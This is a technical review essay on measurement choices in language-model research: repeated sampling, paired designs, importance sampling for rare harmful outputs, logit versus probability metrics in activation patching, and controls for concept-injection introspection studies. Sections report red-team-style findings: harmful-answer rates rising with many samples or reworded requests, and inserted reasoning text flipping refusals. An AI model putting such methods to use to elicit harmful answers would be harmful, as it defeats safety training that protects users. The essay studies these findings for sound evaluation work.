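Miller works through an example of what repeated answers to the same question can achieve. Two models answer about 200 questions, scored right or wrong. The difficulty of the questions is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the two models' expected scores are moderately correlated. With one answer per question from each model, the minimum detectable effect is 13.2 percentage points. With ten it is 7.5. (Miller gives the correlation as 0.5, but because of an arithmetic slip the figures fit a correlation of one third. At 0.5 they would be about 12.8 and 6.8.)

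Collecting more answers to each question soon stops helping much. Even with unlimited answers, the minimum detectable effect couldn't fall below 6.6 points, because the 200 questions themselves vary. Collecting the same 2,000 answers per model from 2,000 different questions would lower it to 4.2 points. Repeated answers are therefore the second choice for estimating an average, useful mainly when the set of questions is fixed. Estimating the rate in a single setting does call for repeated trials, because only trials in that setting measure its rate. The Llama replication ran few trials in each setting, which suited a claim about the average but left the best setting poorly tested.

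Jarmak's evaluation of coding agents shows how misleading a single run can be. One configuration led another by 0.054 on a set of five tasks, mostly because it was ahead by 0.300 on one of them. After Jarmak ran everything three more times, the lead shrank to 0.0035, with a confidence interval that included zero, and the difference on that one task disappeared.

### Pairing the two arms

An intervention study can run every prompt twice, once with the intervention and once without, and analyse the difference for each prompt. Subtracting each prompt's own baseline keeps differences between prompts from obscuring the intervention's effect. Without an injection, for example, Qwen's probability of "yes" was 0.2% on one prompt and 47% on another.

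In Miller's formula, pairing lowers the variance of the difference by twice the covariance between the arms, divided by n. For evenly spread probabilities with a correlation of 0.5, that halves the variance, so the experiment needs half as many questions. (Miller prints a reduction of one third, through the same slip.)

Pairing by prompt helps much less when the answer being counted is sampled and rare. The two arms share a prompt but sample their tokens independently, and when "yes" has a probability of 0.2%, nearly all the variance comes from that sampling. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes/no outcomes, ignores every pair in which both arms gave the same answer, which here would include thousands of prompts that gave "no" twice. Its exact form needs at least six disagreements to reach the 5% level, even if all of them go in the same direction.

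The two runs also have to be identical apart from the intervention. Jarmak abandoned a planned pairing after finding that, although the tasks had the same names, one arm had altered the code repository before the agent saw it. In an injection experiment, a control prompt that doesn't mention injected thoughts would break the pairing in the same way.

### Cutting a score in two

Greedy decoding also removes the sampling noise, but it can raise the variance between questions. Miller considers a true/false test on which the probability of the right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. If each question is scored by that probability, the scores have a variance of 1/12. Greedy decoding rounds every probability above one half up to 1 and the others down to 0, which raises the variance to 1/4. The test then needs three times as many questions for the same standard error. Greedy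 decoding is no better here than drawing one random answer per question, and repeating it only gives the same answers again.

Rounding can also shift the average. If the probabilities are spread evenly from one third to 1, their mean is 67%, but greedy decoding scores 75%, with about five times the variance. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless the researcher wants to study the model at that lower temperature.

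How much information a cut destroys depends on where it falls. Suppose the logit difference between "yes" and "no" follows a bell curve across prompts, and an intervention shifts the whole curve slightly. A researcher who compares the average logit difference in two separate sets of prompts needs a certain number of prompts. One who records only whether each prompt is above or below a cut needs more:

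| Position of the cut | Prompts needed, relative to using the full score |
|---|---|
| At the middle of the curve | 1.6 times |
| Two standard deviations away | 7.6 times |
| Three standard deviations away | 69 times |

Under greedy decoding, a yes/no answer changes when the logit difference between the two options crosses zero. With vgel's plain prompt, the difference was −6.5 before the injection. Unless the difference varies a lot between prompts, very few prompts would be close enough to zero for a small shift to change their answers.

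### Estimating rare behaviour without plain counting

When a behaviour is rare, the relative standard error of its estimated rate is about one over the square root of the number of times it occurs in the sample. So 100 occurrences give an error of about 10%, and 500 give one under 5%. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) wanted about 500 examples of behaviours as rare as one in 100,000, such as swearing in reply to an innocent question, so they had to sample 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts. This was feasible because they used a very small model and stopped each response at 50 tokens.

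Most researchers stop sampling far earlier, and where they stop can change the verdict. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. With one greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%. Qwen2.5-7B started at the same 1.6% and reached 64%. They report that Llama looked safer than Qwen with few samples, but that the order changed after 1,000 samples per request.

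To avoid drawing so many samples, they used importance sampling, with a steering vector as part of the measuring equipment. The procedure has four steps:

1. Steer the model so that it gives harmful answers more often.
2. Sample answers from the steered model, and have a judge mark the harmful ones.
3. Give each harmful answer a weight, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. Harmless answers count as zero.
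4. Average over all the samples.

The weights correct for the steering, so the weighted average estimates the original model's rate. Suppose a steered model said "yes" half the time, while the original model said it with the 0.522% probability from the "cat" injection. Each sampled "yes" would have a weight of 0.522/50, or about 0.01. With 100 samples, the standard error would be a tenth of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 19,000 answers to be as precise. For a one-word answer, the researcher could read the probability directly, so the method saves work only on longer answers, such as a harmful paragraph.

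The estimate's precision depends on how closely the steered model's harmful answers resemble the original model's. Angell and colleagues tuned the steering strength, blended the two models' token probabilities, and had the original model take over each answer after a certain number of tokens. Their estimates then broadly agreed with plain counts while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

That check has limits. The plain counts came from 10,000 samples per request, and ten harmful answers in 10,000 are compatible with any true rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%. (The paper misprints the upper end as 0.018%.) Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which the plain count was zero. For one request, they report a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹² from Microsoft's Phi-4, which is too small to confirm by counting.

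The method is also most likely to go wrong when the estimate is that low. It is correct on average over many repetitions, but if the steered model seldom produces the kind of harmful answer that the original model tends to give, most repetitions will be too low and a few will be far too high. Xun and colleagues found such a mismatch on their swearing task, where the steered model produced strings of broken words while the original model's real examples were ordinary sentences. None of the methods they tested both needed little compute and stayed faithful to the original, and the less faithful ones estimated the rate less accurately. Steering worked for some behaviours and failed for others, largely regardless of how rare they were. Angell and colleagues found good agreement for harmful requests, sycophancy and hallucination, but that agreement may not hold for a new behaviour. A researcher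 can test it first on prompts where the behaviour is common enough to count.

The method also requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, the estimate won't settle much below 0.1%, however many samples are used.

A precise figure for one wording of a request is also a poor guide to the behaviour in general, because the probability of a harmful answer can vary greatly between wordings. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of the 25 rewordings.

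Some methods address the variation between prompts by estimating how often a randomly drawn prompt triggers a given output. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), Wu and Hilton (2025) defined this problem and applied importance sampling to the prompts. Standard techniques for rare events are hard to apply to text, which changes only in whole tokens, so the 2026 paper searches among the model's activations instead. Angell and colleagues instead used their estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict how likely a batch of unseen requests was to include one above a given level of risk, and the predictions matched the remaining 70% well.

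## Logits, probabilities and accuracy on the same experiment

Reading a model's probabilities directly removes the sampling noise, but the researcher still has to choose a scale on which to report the change. If a model has only two possible answers, with logits a and b, softmax gives the first answer a probability of

p = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Only the logit difference, a − b, matters. Adding one to it multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72, wherever it starts. The change in probability depends heavily on the start:

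| Probability before | After adding one logit | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.17 |
| 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.6 |

For small shifts, the change in probability is about p(1 − p) times the shift in logits. That factor is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.01 when p is 99% and 0.001 when p is 0.1%.

The choice of scale can therefore reverse the ranking of two interventions. Suppose the first adds one logit to an answer that starts at 50%, and the second adds three logits to an answer that starts at 0.1%. The second effect is three times as large in logits, but it raises the probability by less than two percentage points, while the first raises it by 23.

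### What each metric leaves out

Real models choose among tens of thousands of tokens, so the metrics can give conflicting results in more ways. Researchers often study this with a task called indirect object identification. The prompt is a sentence like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", and the right continuation is "Mary", the name that appears only once.

Suppose a model gives "Mary" a probability of 30% and "John" 10%, and thousands of other tokens share the remaining 60%. Here are three interventions, each of which changes logits by exactly one:

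| Intervention | Logit difference, "Mary" minus "John" | Log-probability of "Mary" | Probability of "Mary" | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise "Mary" | +1 | +0.58 | 30% to 54% | 0.12 |
| Lower "John" | +1 | +0.07 | 30% to 32% | 0.03 |
| Raise both names | 0 | +0.48 | 30% to 48% | 0.12 |

"Mary" is the most likely token throughout, so its rank and the model's accuracy don't change. The logit difference is the same whether "Mary" rises or "John" falls. The last column is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two output distributions, P and Q, differ. It is the sum, over all tokens, of P × ln(P/Q), and it is zero only if the distributions are identical. To two decimal places, it is the same whether only "Mary" rises or both names do.

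| Metric | What it hides |
|---|---|
| Logit difference | Every token outside the pair; whether the right answer rose or the wrong one fell |
| Log-probability of the right answer | Which rivals it gained on; further gains once it is close to 100% |
| Probability of the right answer | The same, and also large relative changes near 0% |
| Rank of the right answer | Any change that doesn't move it past another token |
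| Accuracy | Any change that doesn't move it into or out of first place |
| KL divergence | Which tokens changed, and whether the change helped the right answer |

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, show two of these blind spots. They studied the naming task in Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training. In the fully trained model with a billion parameters, they replaced the output of one attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) with its average output. The mean logit difference fell by 1.59, but the model still preferred the right name to the wrong one on 99% of prompts. Early in its training, a smaller Pythia model gave the right name an average probability of 1.2% and the repeated name 2.4%. The logit difference compares only those two names and leaves out the other 96% of the probability.

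### Factual recall in GPT-2 XL

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) made what they believe was the first systematic study of how such choices affect activation patching. They re-examined the claim by Meng and colleagues (2022) that models recall facts mainly at the last token of the subject, in the MLPs of the middle layers. MLPs are blocks that process each position in the text separately.

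The experiment used OpenAI's GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of prompts, such as one about which city the Eiffel Tower is in and one about the city of the Kinkakuji Temple. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP outputs from the original prompt into a run on a corrupted version, at one token position in five adjacent layers at once. The more this restored the right answer, the more important they judged those outputs to be.

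They corrupted the prompts in two ways:

- **Gaussian noising** adds random noise to the vectors that represent the subject's tokens. The noise has three times the standard deviation of those vectors in the dataset.
- **Symmetric token replacement** swaps the subject for a related one with the same number of tokens, such as another landmark.

For each kind of corruption, Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens:

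| Corruption | Ratio in probability | Ratio in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With replacement, the last subject token has the larger effect on both metrics, but its lead is far greater in probability. With noise, which position matters more depends on the metric. The probabilities then support the claim about the last subject token, while the logit differences are evidence against it. Zhang and Nanda found the same tendency when they restored three or ten layers at once, and in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model.

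The softmax formula suggests a cause for this gap, though they don't derive it. GPT-2 XL's average logit difference on these prompts is 6.85 in favour of the right answer. Replacement swaps in the other prompt of the pair, so the corrupted run starts at about −6.85. If there were only two answers, the right one would then have a probability of 0.1%. A patch that restored a quarter of the gap in logits would raise it to 3%, and one that restored half would raise it to 50%. The second patch's effect is twice as large in logits but about 16 times as large in probability. Heimersheim and Nanda warn more generally that probability exaggerates effects near a threshold and shrinks the rest, which makes patching plots look too sharp.

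(Zhang and Nanda's main text gives 49.0% as the model's accuracy on these prompts, while their appendix gives the same number as its average probability for the right token. The appendix is probably correct, since it lists similar probabilities for two other models.)

The choice between noise and replacement also mattered. Restoring the last subject token produced a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak almost disappeared with replacement, regardless of the metric. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes a similar problem with circuits, the sets of components that researchers credit with a task. Researchers usually test a circuit by disabling everything outside it and checking whether the model still performs the task. Replacing the disabled components' activations with activations from other prompts gave systematically lower scores than replacing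 them with average activations.

### Components that push against the right answer

Some components make the right answer less likely. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues had identified three "name mover" heads, which raise the logit of the right name in the naming task, and two "negative name movers", which lower it. Zhang and Nanda tested which metrics could be used to find these heads again.

They first replaced the second "John" with "Mary" and restored one head's output at a time. A head counted as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. Logit difference was enough to detect both negative name movers, but probability missed one of them, head 10 in layer 11. The arithmetic explains why:

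1. In the corrupted run, the original right name had an average probability of only 3%. Since a probability can't be negative, no head could lower it by more than 3 points.
2. The mean effect was +0.3 points, with a standard deviation of 1.5. To be detected, a harmful head had to lower the probability by at least 2.7 points.
3. A head therefore had to remove about nine tenths of the remaining probability. The missed head removed 2.2 points, almost three quarters of it.

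When Zhang and Nanda used noise instead, the right name still had a probability of 13% in the corrupted run. Harmful heads therefore had more room to lower it, and measuring probability was enough to detect both negative name movers. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability fell to 0.05%. Measuring probability no longer detected either head, but measuring logit difference still did.

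In another test they corrupted only the first mention of each name:

| Corruption | Metric | Name movers detected (of 3) | Negative name movers detected (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Logit difference | 3 | 2 |
| Replacement | Probability | 1 | 0 |
| Replacement | KL divergence | 3 | 0 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3 | 2 |
| Noise | Probability | 3 | 0 |
| Noise | KL divergence | 3 | 0 |

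A floor can't explain why KL divergence missed the negative heads, because a harmful patch can push the output arbitrarily far from the original. The detection rule may be part of the reason, since its cutoff depends on the spread of effects and a few heads with very large effects make the others harder to detect. The comparison also isn't fully independent, because Wang and colleagues had relied on logit difference to map these heads.

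Dividing by the starting probability doesn't solve the problem. Stolfo and colleagues used a relative measure of this kind to study arithmetic. When Zhang and Nanda tried it on GPT-J with replacement, one group of layers stood out extremely sharply because the starting probabilities were tiny and dividing by them magnified every difference. A rise from 0.01% to 0.1% counts as 900% on this measure, and a rise from 10% to 50% counts as 400%. In logits, the two shifts are almost equal, at 2.3 and 2.2.

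### Why logit difference became the default

Zhang and Nanda recommended logit difference and advised against probability. The following year, Heimersheim and Nanda broadened this advice. They recommended computing several metrics, which takes little extra work once the model has run, and trusting logit difference the most when the metrics disagree.

Their main reason is that each component adds its output to a running total of activations, and the logits are close to a linear function of the final total. If a head always lowers the logit of a repeated name by one, it adds one to the logit difference whatever the other components do. How much the same head changes the probability depends on how likely the name already was. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding two to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by 40.

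A logit difference also lets the researcher choose which effects to exclude. A head that raises the logits of all names equally makes the model more likely to produce a name, but doesn't help it choose the right one. Subtracting the logit of "John" from that of "Mary" cancels out this head's contribution, whereas the probability of "Mary" would include it.

Heimersheim and Nanda plot several metrics for one patching experiment on GPT-2 medium, using a prompt about which city the Eiffel Tower is in. The rank of the correct answer jumps around layer 15, where its logit overtakes those of the last competing tokens, but the rank does not reflect the other changes. Around layer 17, a modest rise in logit difference corresponds to a steep rise in probability. After that, log-probability and probability level off, even though the logit difference can keep growing.

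Later studies suggest that the choice of metric makes little difference in some settings. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that using KL divergence did not qualitatively change its conclusions. In practice, though, rounding could turn a token's probability into exactly zero, which made the divergence infinite. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) found similar results with logit differences and with a KL measure that accounts for direction by comparing the patched output with both the steered and the unsteered output.

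### Where logit difference fails

Heimersheim and Nanda also describe how a logit difference can produce a false positive. In a corrupted run, the model usually gives the wrong answer a high probability. A patch that only damages the model makes all tokens more equally likely, so it lowers the wrong answer's probability and raises the logit difference.

Suppose the logit difference is +4 on the original prompt and −4 on the corrupted one. Researchers usually rescale such results so that the corrupted run scores 0% and the original 100%. A patch that wrecked the model completely, leaving every token equally likely, would have a logit difference of zero and a score of 50%. The probability of the right answer could meanwhile have fallen from 2% to almost nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the logit or log-probability of each answer separately. (Logit differences can also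 mislead on control questions whose "yes" probability is near 0%.)

Dahiya and Blondin tested whether random vectors could improve the logit difference as much as a patch from a matching prompt. An early version of the smaller Pythia wrongly preferred the repeated name, with a mean logit difference of −0.75. Replacing its activations at the second mention of that name with activations from the matching prompt raised the logit difference to +0.20. Random vectors of the same length raised it to +0.17. Without this control, they could have credited the improvement to information from the matching prompt, when disrupting the original activations was enough to produce nearly all of it.

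Dahiya and Blondin also used a stricter metric, the logit of the right name minus the higher of the logits for the repeated name and an unrelated one. Replacing the outputs of a selected group of heads raised the ordinary logit difference in all four early models they tested, with 95% intervals above zero. On the stricter metric, the interval was above zero in only two of the four. They therefore limited their general conclusion to the preference between the two names in the prompt.

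Other recent studies address the same weakness in different ways. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports the log-probability of each answer alongside the logit difference. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the correct option's logit with the mean logit of all four options in a multiple-choice question. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026) counts an intervention as evidence only if it stands out from random interventions in both probability and log-odds.

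A newer difficulty arises when researchers train a patch instead of copying one. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) examines a method that learns which direction in an activation to copy from one run to another. In a small Qwen model judging a film review, copying the whole final activation moved the logit difference by exactly the full gap between the two prompts, but copying only the learned direction moved it about three times as far.

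One part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole if the remaining parts have the opposite effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to that of the whole, so here the rest of the activation must contribute about minus two. The method's usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects, so it selects directions like this. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, to target exactly the full gap, most of the excess disappeared. A larger logit difference is therefore not automatically stronger evidence that the network itself uses that direction. Accuracy often hides the excess, because copying the whole activation may already be enough to flip the answer.

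### An outcome at its ceiling

A ceiling normally makes an effect look smaller, but Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, reports a case in which the measured effects instead had erratic signs. The experiment copied activations between matched requests with different moral content, then measured both the model's tendency to refuse and its moral judgement of the request.

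In OLMo-3-7B, the patch changed refusal by a consistent −0.083. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal rose for some pairs and fell for others, with a median change of +0.029 and a standard deviation of 0.31. The same patch changed Llama's moral judgements consistently, so Reblitz-Richardson concluded that the patch worked and that the refusal measure was near its ceiling. Llama had already refused the harmful requests 83% to 100% of the time before the patch. The scatter also grew with the severity of the requests, as one would expect if the ceiling caused it.

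This diagnosis is plausible, but a ceiling explains only why refusal couldn't rise, not why it changed so much in both directions. The choice of layer may have contributed. In a later test, removing harmful content consistently lowered Llama's refusal measure when Reblitz-Richardson patched layer 8, 12 or 14, but had almost no effect at layer 16, apparently because earlier layers had already determined the answer. The evidence comes from a single research programme.

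In a second case, which is easier to interpret, Reblitz-Richardson started the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with text arguing that a request was either harmful or harmless. Text arguing for harm made the model refuse all seven harmless requests, but text arguing for harmlessness didn't make it comply with any of the seven harmful ones. This is weak evidence that reasoning can push the model only towards refusal. The model already refused the harmful requests reliably, which made them much harder to flip, and zero out of seven is compatible with a true compliance rate as high as 35%.

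Reblitz-Richardson generally advises testing on requests that the model refuses about half the time, where a shift in logits also changes the probability most. Only 5.6% of the test items fell in this middle range for GPT-OSS, so the next experiment varied the strength of the argument instead. With strong arguments, the model switched from refusing to complying on six out of ten harmful requests.

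## When the finer measure misleads

A logit difference measures even small changes in a model's preference for "yes" over "no", whatever causes them. A concept injection experiment is meant to show that the model noticed something in its own activations, but the logit difference would also rise if a large added vector made the model more inclined to say "yes" to any question. A more sensitive measure doesn't rule this out, and it can make a side effect too small to change the model's answer look like a clear result.

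Researchers guard against this with control questions. They inject the same vector but ask an unrelated question whose answer is plainly "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey ran this control on Claude Opus 4.1 and found no rise in the rate of "yes" answers. But "yes" starts out so unlikely on an obvious question that its logit can rise a long way without producing any more "yes" answers.

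### A shift towards "yes" on every question

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) ran the control on the logits of Llama-3.1-8B. They told the model that they might inject a thought at a particular sentence, such as "The door opens slowly", added a steering vector at that sentence's tokens, and asked whether the model had detected an injection. They tried ten concepts at eight layers and five strengths. Without an injection, the logit of "YES" was 3.96 below that of "NO", and they subtracted this baseline before scoring the answers. With the strongest injection at the first layer, detection accuracy was 97.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

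The same injections had almost the same effect on the factual control questions. At that setting, the logit difference rose by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on the controls. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by an average of 0.01 logits. The 97.3% is therefore no evidence that the model detected anything. From layer 8 onwards, injections slightly lowered both logit differences, shifting them away from "yes".

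Counting the model's answers, though a cruder measure, would have worked better here. Adding 3.19 to −3.96 still leaves "no" ahead by 0.77, so with greedy decoding the model would typically have denied the injection. A researcher would then have found little or no detection, which is the right conclusion on this evidence.

### Asking where instead of whether

The same model did much better when Hahami and colleagues changed the question. They gave it ten numbered sentences, injected a vector at one of them, and asked which sentence had the injected thought. A general preference for "yes" can't help here, because the answer is a number. They injected at each of the ten positions in turn, so a model that always chose the same position would be right only one time in ten. With injections at layer 2, the model chose the right sentence up to 88% of the time.

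In another task they injected the same vector into two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths and asked again, so that a preference for "1" or "2" would cancel out. Accuracy reached 83% at layer 3, compared with 50% by chance. Both abilities depended on injecting early. Localisation fell to chance beyond layer 8, and strength comparison beyond layer 10.

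These are the best results from a sweep, and typical settings score much lower. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026), a follow-up on six Llama and Gemma models, reports both best and average scores. On localisation with ten sentences, the eight-billion-parameter Llama reached 100% at its best setting but averaged 16.8% over all layers and strengths. The one-billion-parameter Llama was at chance, averaging 9.6%, but training it on the task raised its average to 60.6%.

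Hahami and colleagues call these abilities partial introspection. The results show that the model's answer depends on where the injection was and how strong it was, but not that the model recognises an injection as such. The model might just as readily pick a sentence that stands out for some other reason, such as being full of typing errors, and neither task tests for that.

### Fourteen models and a movement towards uncertainty

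*Introspection or entropy?* (2026) extends the comparison with factual questions to 14 open models from five families. The author injected 50 concepts at seven depths and five strengths, measured how far each injection moved the answer to the detection question towards "yes", and subtracted how far it moved the answers to questions such as "Is the Earth flat?". The mean difference was +0.013 logits, with a 95% interval from −0.138 to +0.163.

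Individual models scored far from zero. Qwen-1.7B scored +4.14 and Llama-3B +3.27, while OLMo-7B scored −2.79 and Qwen-32B −2.83. With scores this far apart, the published interval is too narrow to support a claim about open models in general. If each model counts as one observation, those four scores alone imply an interval of at least one logit either side of the mean. The average is compatible with either no general ability to detect injections or a moderate one.

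The author attributes the shifts to the injection weakening whatever preference the model already had. Questions that started with a strong "no" moved furthest towards "yes", and those that started near zero moved less. Heimersheim and Nanda warned that patches that merely damage the model can have a similar effect.

To separate this from a bias towards "yes", the author reversed the questions. The detection question became "Was this a control trial (no injection)?", and the factual questions became, for example, "Is the Earth round?". A bias towards "yes" would push these answers further towards "yes", while a movement towards uncertainty would pull them towards "no". The averages for each model were mixed. In Qwen-8B and Gemma-27B, the factual answers moved strongly towards "no", as the uncertainty account predicts. In Gemma-1B, both kinds of question moved towards "yes". In Mistral-123B,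 the detection answer moved towards "no" and the factual answers towards "yes". The pattern became much clearer when the author plotted individual questions by their starting logit difference, which showed that large differences of either sign shrank towards zero.

Such a movement could also explain why an injection lowered Llama-3.3-70B's very high probability of "yes" in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' tests when the prompt included a document on introspection.

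If this account is right, subtracting a control shift doesn't fully remove the general effect. Suppose an injection shrinks every logit difference by a fifth. The logit difference on a detection question rises by 0.8 if it starts at −4, and the one on a factual question rises by 3 if it starts at −15. The subtraction gives −2.2, although both shrank by the same proportion. With the starting points reversed, it would give +2.2. Some of the large scores of opposite sign in single models may have arisen this way. A fairer control question would start with about the same logit difference as the detection question.

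The same post describes a test that needs no factual questions. The author asked each model whether it had detected a thought about a named word, such as "oceans", while injecting either the vector for that word or the vector for a very different one, such as "masquerades". A model that could tell what had been injected should say "yes" more readily when the vector matches the word. None of the 14 models showed a significant difference between matching and mismatched vectors.

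This agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's finding that models detect an injection without identifying the concept. It also casts doubt on the correct names that models sometimes give. In most of these experiments, the vector remains active while the model writes its answer, which raises the probability of the concept's own tokens. A model that has already said "yes, the injected thought is about" may then name the concept only because those tokens have become more likely. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen3-235B's rate of correct identification dropped sharply.

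### A control that looks clean on one scale

vgel ran control questions on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with the long prompt, which includes the text on introspection, and reported no significant shift. In percentage points that is true. The picture changes in logits:

| Question and injected concept | "Yes" before | "Yes" after | Change in points | Change in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, "cat" | 0.757% | 53.1% | 52.3 | 5.0 |
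| Controls, "cat" | 0.001% | 0.005% | 0.004 | 1.6 |
| Detection, "bread" | 0.757% | 20.2% | 19.4 | 3.5 |
| Controls, "bread" | 0.001% | 0.003% | 0.002 | 1.1 |

The figures in the last column are calculated from rounded averages, and vgel did not report them. They are only rough for the controls. Both averages used to calculate the "cat" shift have one significant digit, so the shift could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.4 logits. The average over questions also depends mostly on the few questions with the highest probability of "yes", and the standard deviation (0.006 points) was larger than the average change.

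Even so, the probabilities can't establish that injection left the answers to the control questions unchanged. If "yes" has a probability of 0.001%, multiplying its odds by five raises that probability by only 0.004 percentage points. Because a control needs a clear right answer, vgel removed every question to which the uninjected model gave "yes" a probability above 1%. On the questions that remained, a general shift toward "yes" would barely show in percentage points.

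Most of the "cat" effect remains after the comparison. If the injection added 1.6 logits to every question, it would raise the probability of the detection answer from 0.757% to about 3.7%, far short of the observed 53.1%. That uniform increase would account for about a third of the shift in logits. If the injection instead shrank every logit difference by the same proportion, the shrinkage would account for about a seventh of the shift.

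The small effect with the plain prompt is less certain. Injecting "cat" raised the logit difference by 1.25 and "bread" raised it by 0.25, but neither increase is larger than the rough shift on the controls. vgel ran the controls only with the long prompt, so their shift with the plain prompt is unknown. The rise in "yes" shows that the "cat" injection affected the answer, but the effect may not have come through anything specific to the question.

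The control in Lindsey's study is more limited in the same way, because a count is less sensitive near zero than a probability. A general shift toward "yes" could in principle produce some "yes" answers to the detection question and none to "Is the Earth flat?", if the probability of a "yes" to the second question started much lower.

Lederman and Mahowald used the logit lens on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B, to compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on simple questions with the answer "no". Injection substantially lowered the ratio of "yes" to "no" on these questions but raised it on the detection question. Neither a general bias towards "yes" nor a general movement towards uncertainty would produce this result.

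But plain factual questions may be too unlike the detection question to reveal a narrower bias. Lederman and Mahowald therefore kept the story about a researcher who manipulates the model and changed only the question. At one of the better combinations of layer and strength, Qwen3 agreed 29% of the time that it now felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than for the detection question at that layer, so Lederman and Mahowald still conclude that the model detects injections. However, a large share of its "yes" answers may come from a tendency to accept strange claims in this kind of conversation.

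### Ambiguous questions, noise and nine concepts

In the fuller study of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, the steering ended before the question, which leaves a lasting disturbance of the cached results as a possible cause of the rise in "yes". They tested for one with four kinds of control question, all with the accurate description of the injection:

| Type of question | Example | Largest shift in "yes" |
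|---|---|---|
| Always no | Is Australia larger than Asia? | under 0.2 points |
| Always yes | Is the Earth a planet? | under 0.2 points |
| Ambiguous | Does pineapple belong on pizza? | 8.0 points |
| Confusing | Do snakes have eyelids? | 25.8 points |
| Detection question | Do you detect an injected thought? | 39.1 points |

The first two rows are the weakest evidence, even though they look the most reassuring, because their questions start at nearly 0% or 100%. A question that starts at 99.99% could lose a quarter of its logit difference and still be at 99.9%. The ambiguous questions start near 50%, where a probability responds most to a change in logits. A general shift of three logits towards "yes" would raise such a question by about 45 points, so the largest observed change of 8 points is good evidence against that kind of shift. The ambiguous questions can't test for a movement towards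 uncertainty, though, because they already start out uncertain.

The model answers the confusing questions unreliably, and in several conditions its answers to them shifted more than its answer to the detection question. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that injection may interact with uncertainty. But a shift towards uncertainty alone can't raise the probability of "yes" from below 50% to well above it. With the document on introspection, Qwen2.5-72B had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, which implies that its average probability of "yes" after an injection was at least 77%.

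They also replaced each concept vector with random noise of the same length. Averaged over 16 prompts, noise raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 points and the concept vectors raised it by 21.1. In the one exception, noise raised it by 10.9 points and the concept vectors by 45.1. So the length of the vectors alone doesn't explain the effect. But vectors of equal length can disturb the model's computation by different amounts, and a random direction may have little influence on the later layers. The noise control shows that concept vectors have a different effect from random ones, but it doesn't show that the model recognises what they represent.

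The best evidence for recognition comes from a multiple-choice test. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a steering vector for one of nine concepts, removed it, and then showed the model a numbered list of all nine plus "no injection". They shuffled the list five times and averaged the results. The model answers with a digit whose meaning changes with each shuffle, so a vector that merely made the word "love" more likely wouldn't produce the right answer. They took the digit probabilities from layer 62 of 64, where the signal was strongest, and left "no injection" out of the analysis.

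They summarised the answers by their mutual information with the injected concepts:

MI = Σ P(i, j) × log₂ [P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j))]

Here i is the injected concept, j is the predicted one, and the sum runs over all pairs. The result is zero if the prediction doesn't depend on the injection, and log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, if the model always picks the right concept out of nine equally frequent ones. With the accurate description, the measured value was 0.61 bits without a document and 1.05 bits with the document on introspection. One bit halves a set of equally likely possibilities, so 1.05 bits corresponds to narrowing nine concepts down to about four. The highest value for any of the 24 prompts was 1.66 bits.

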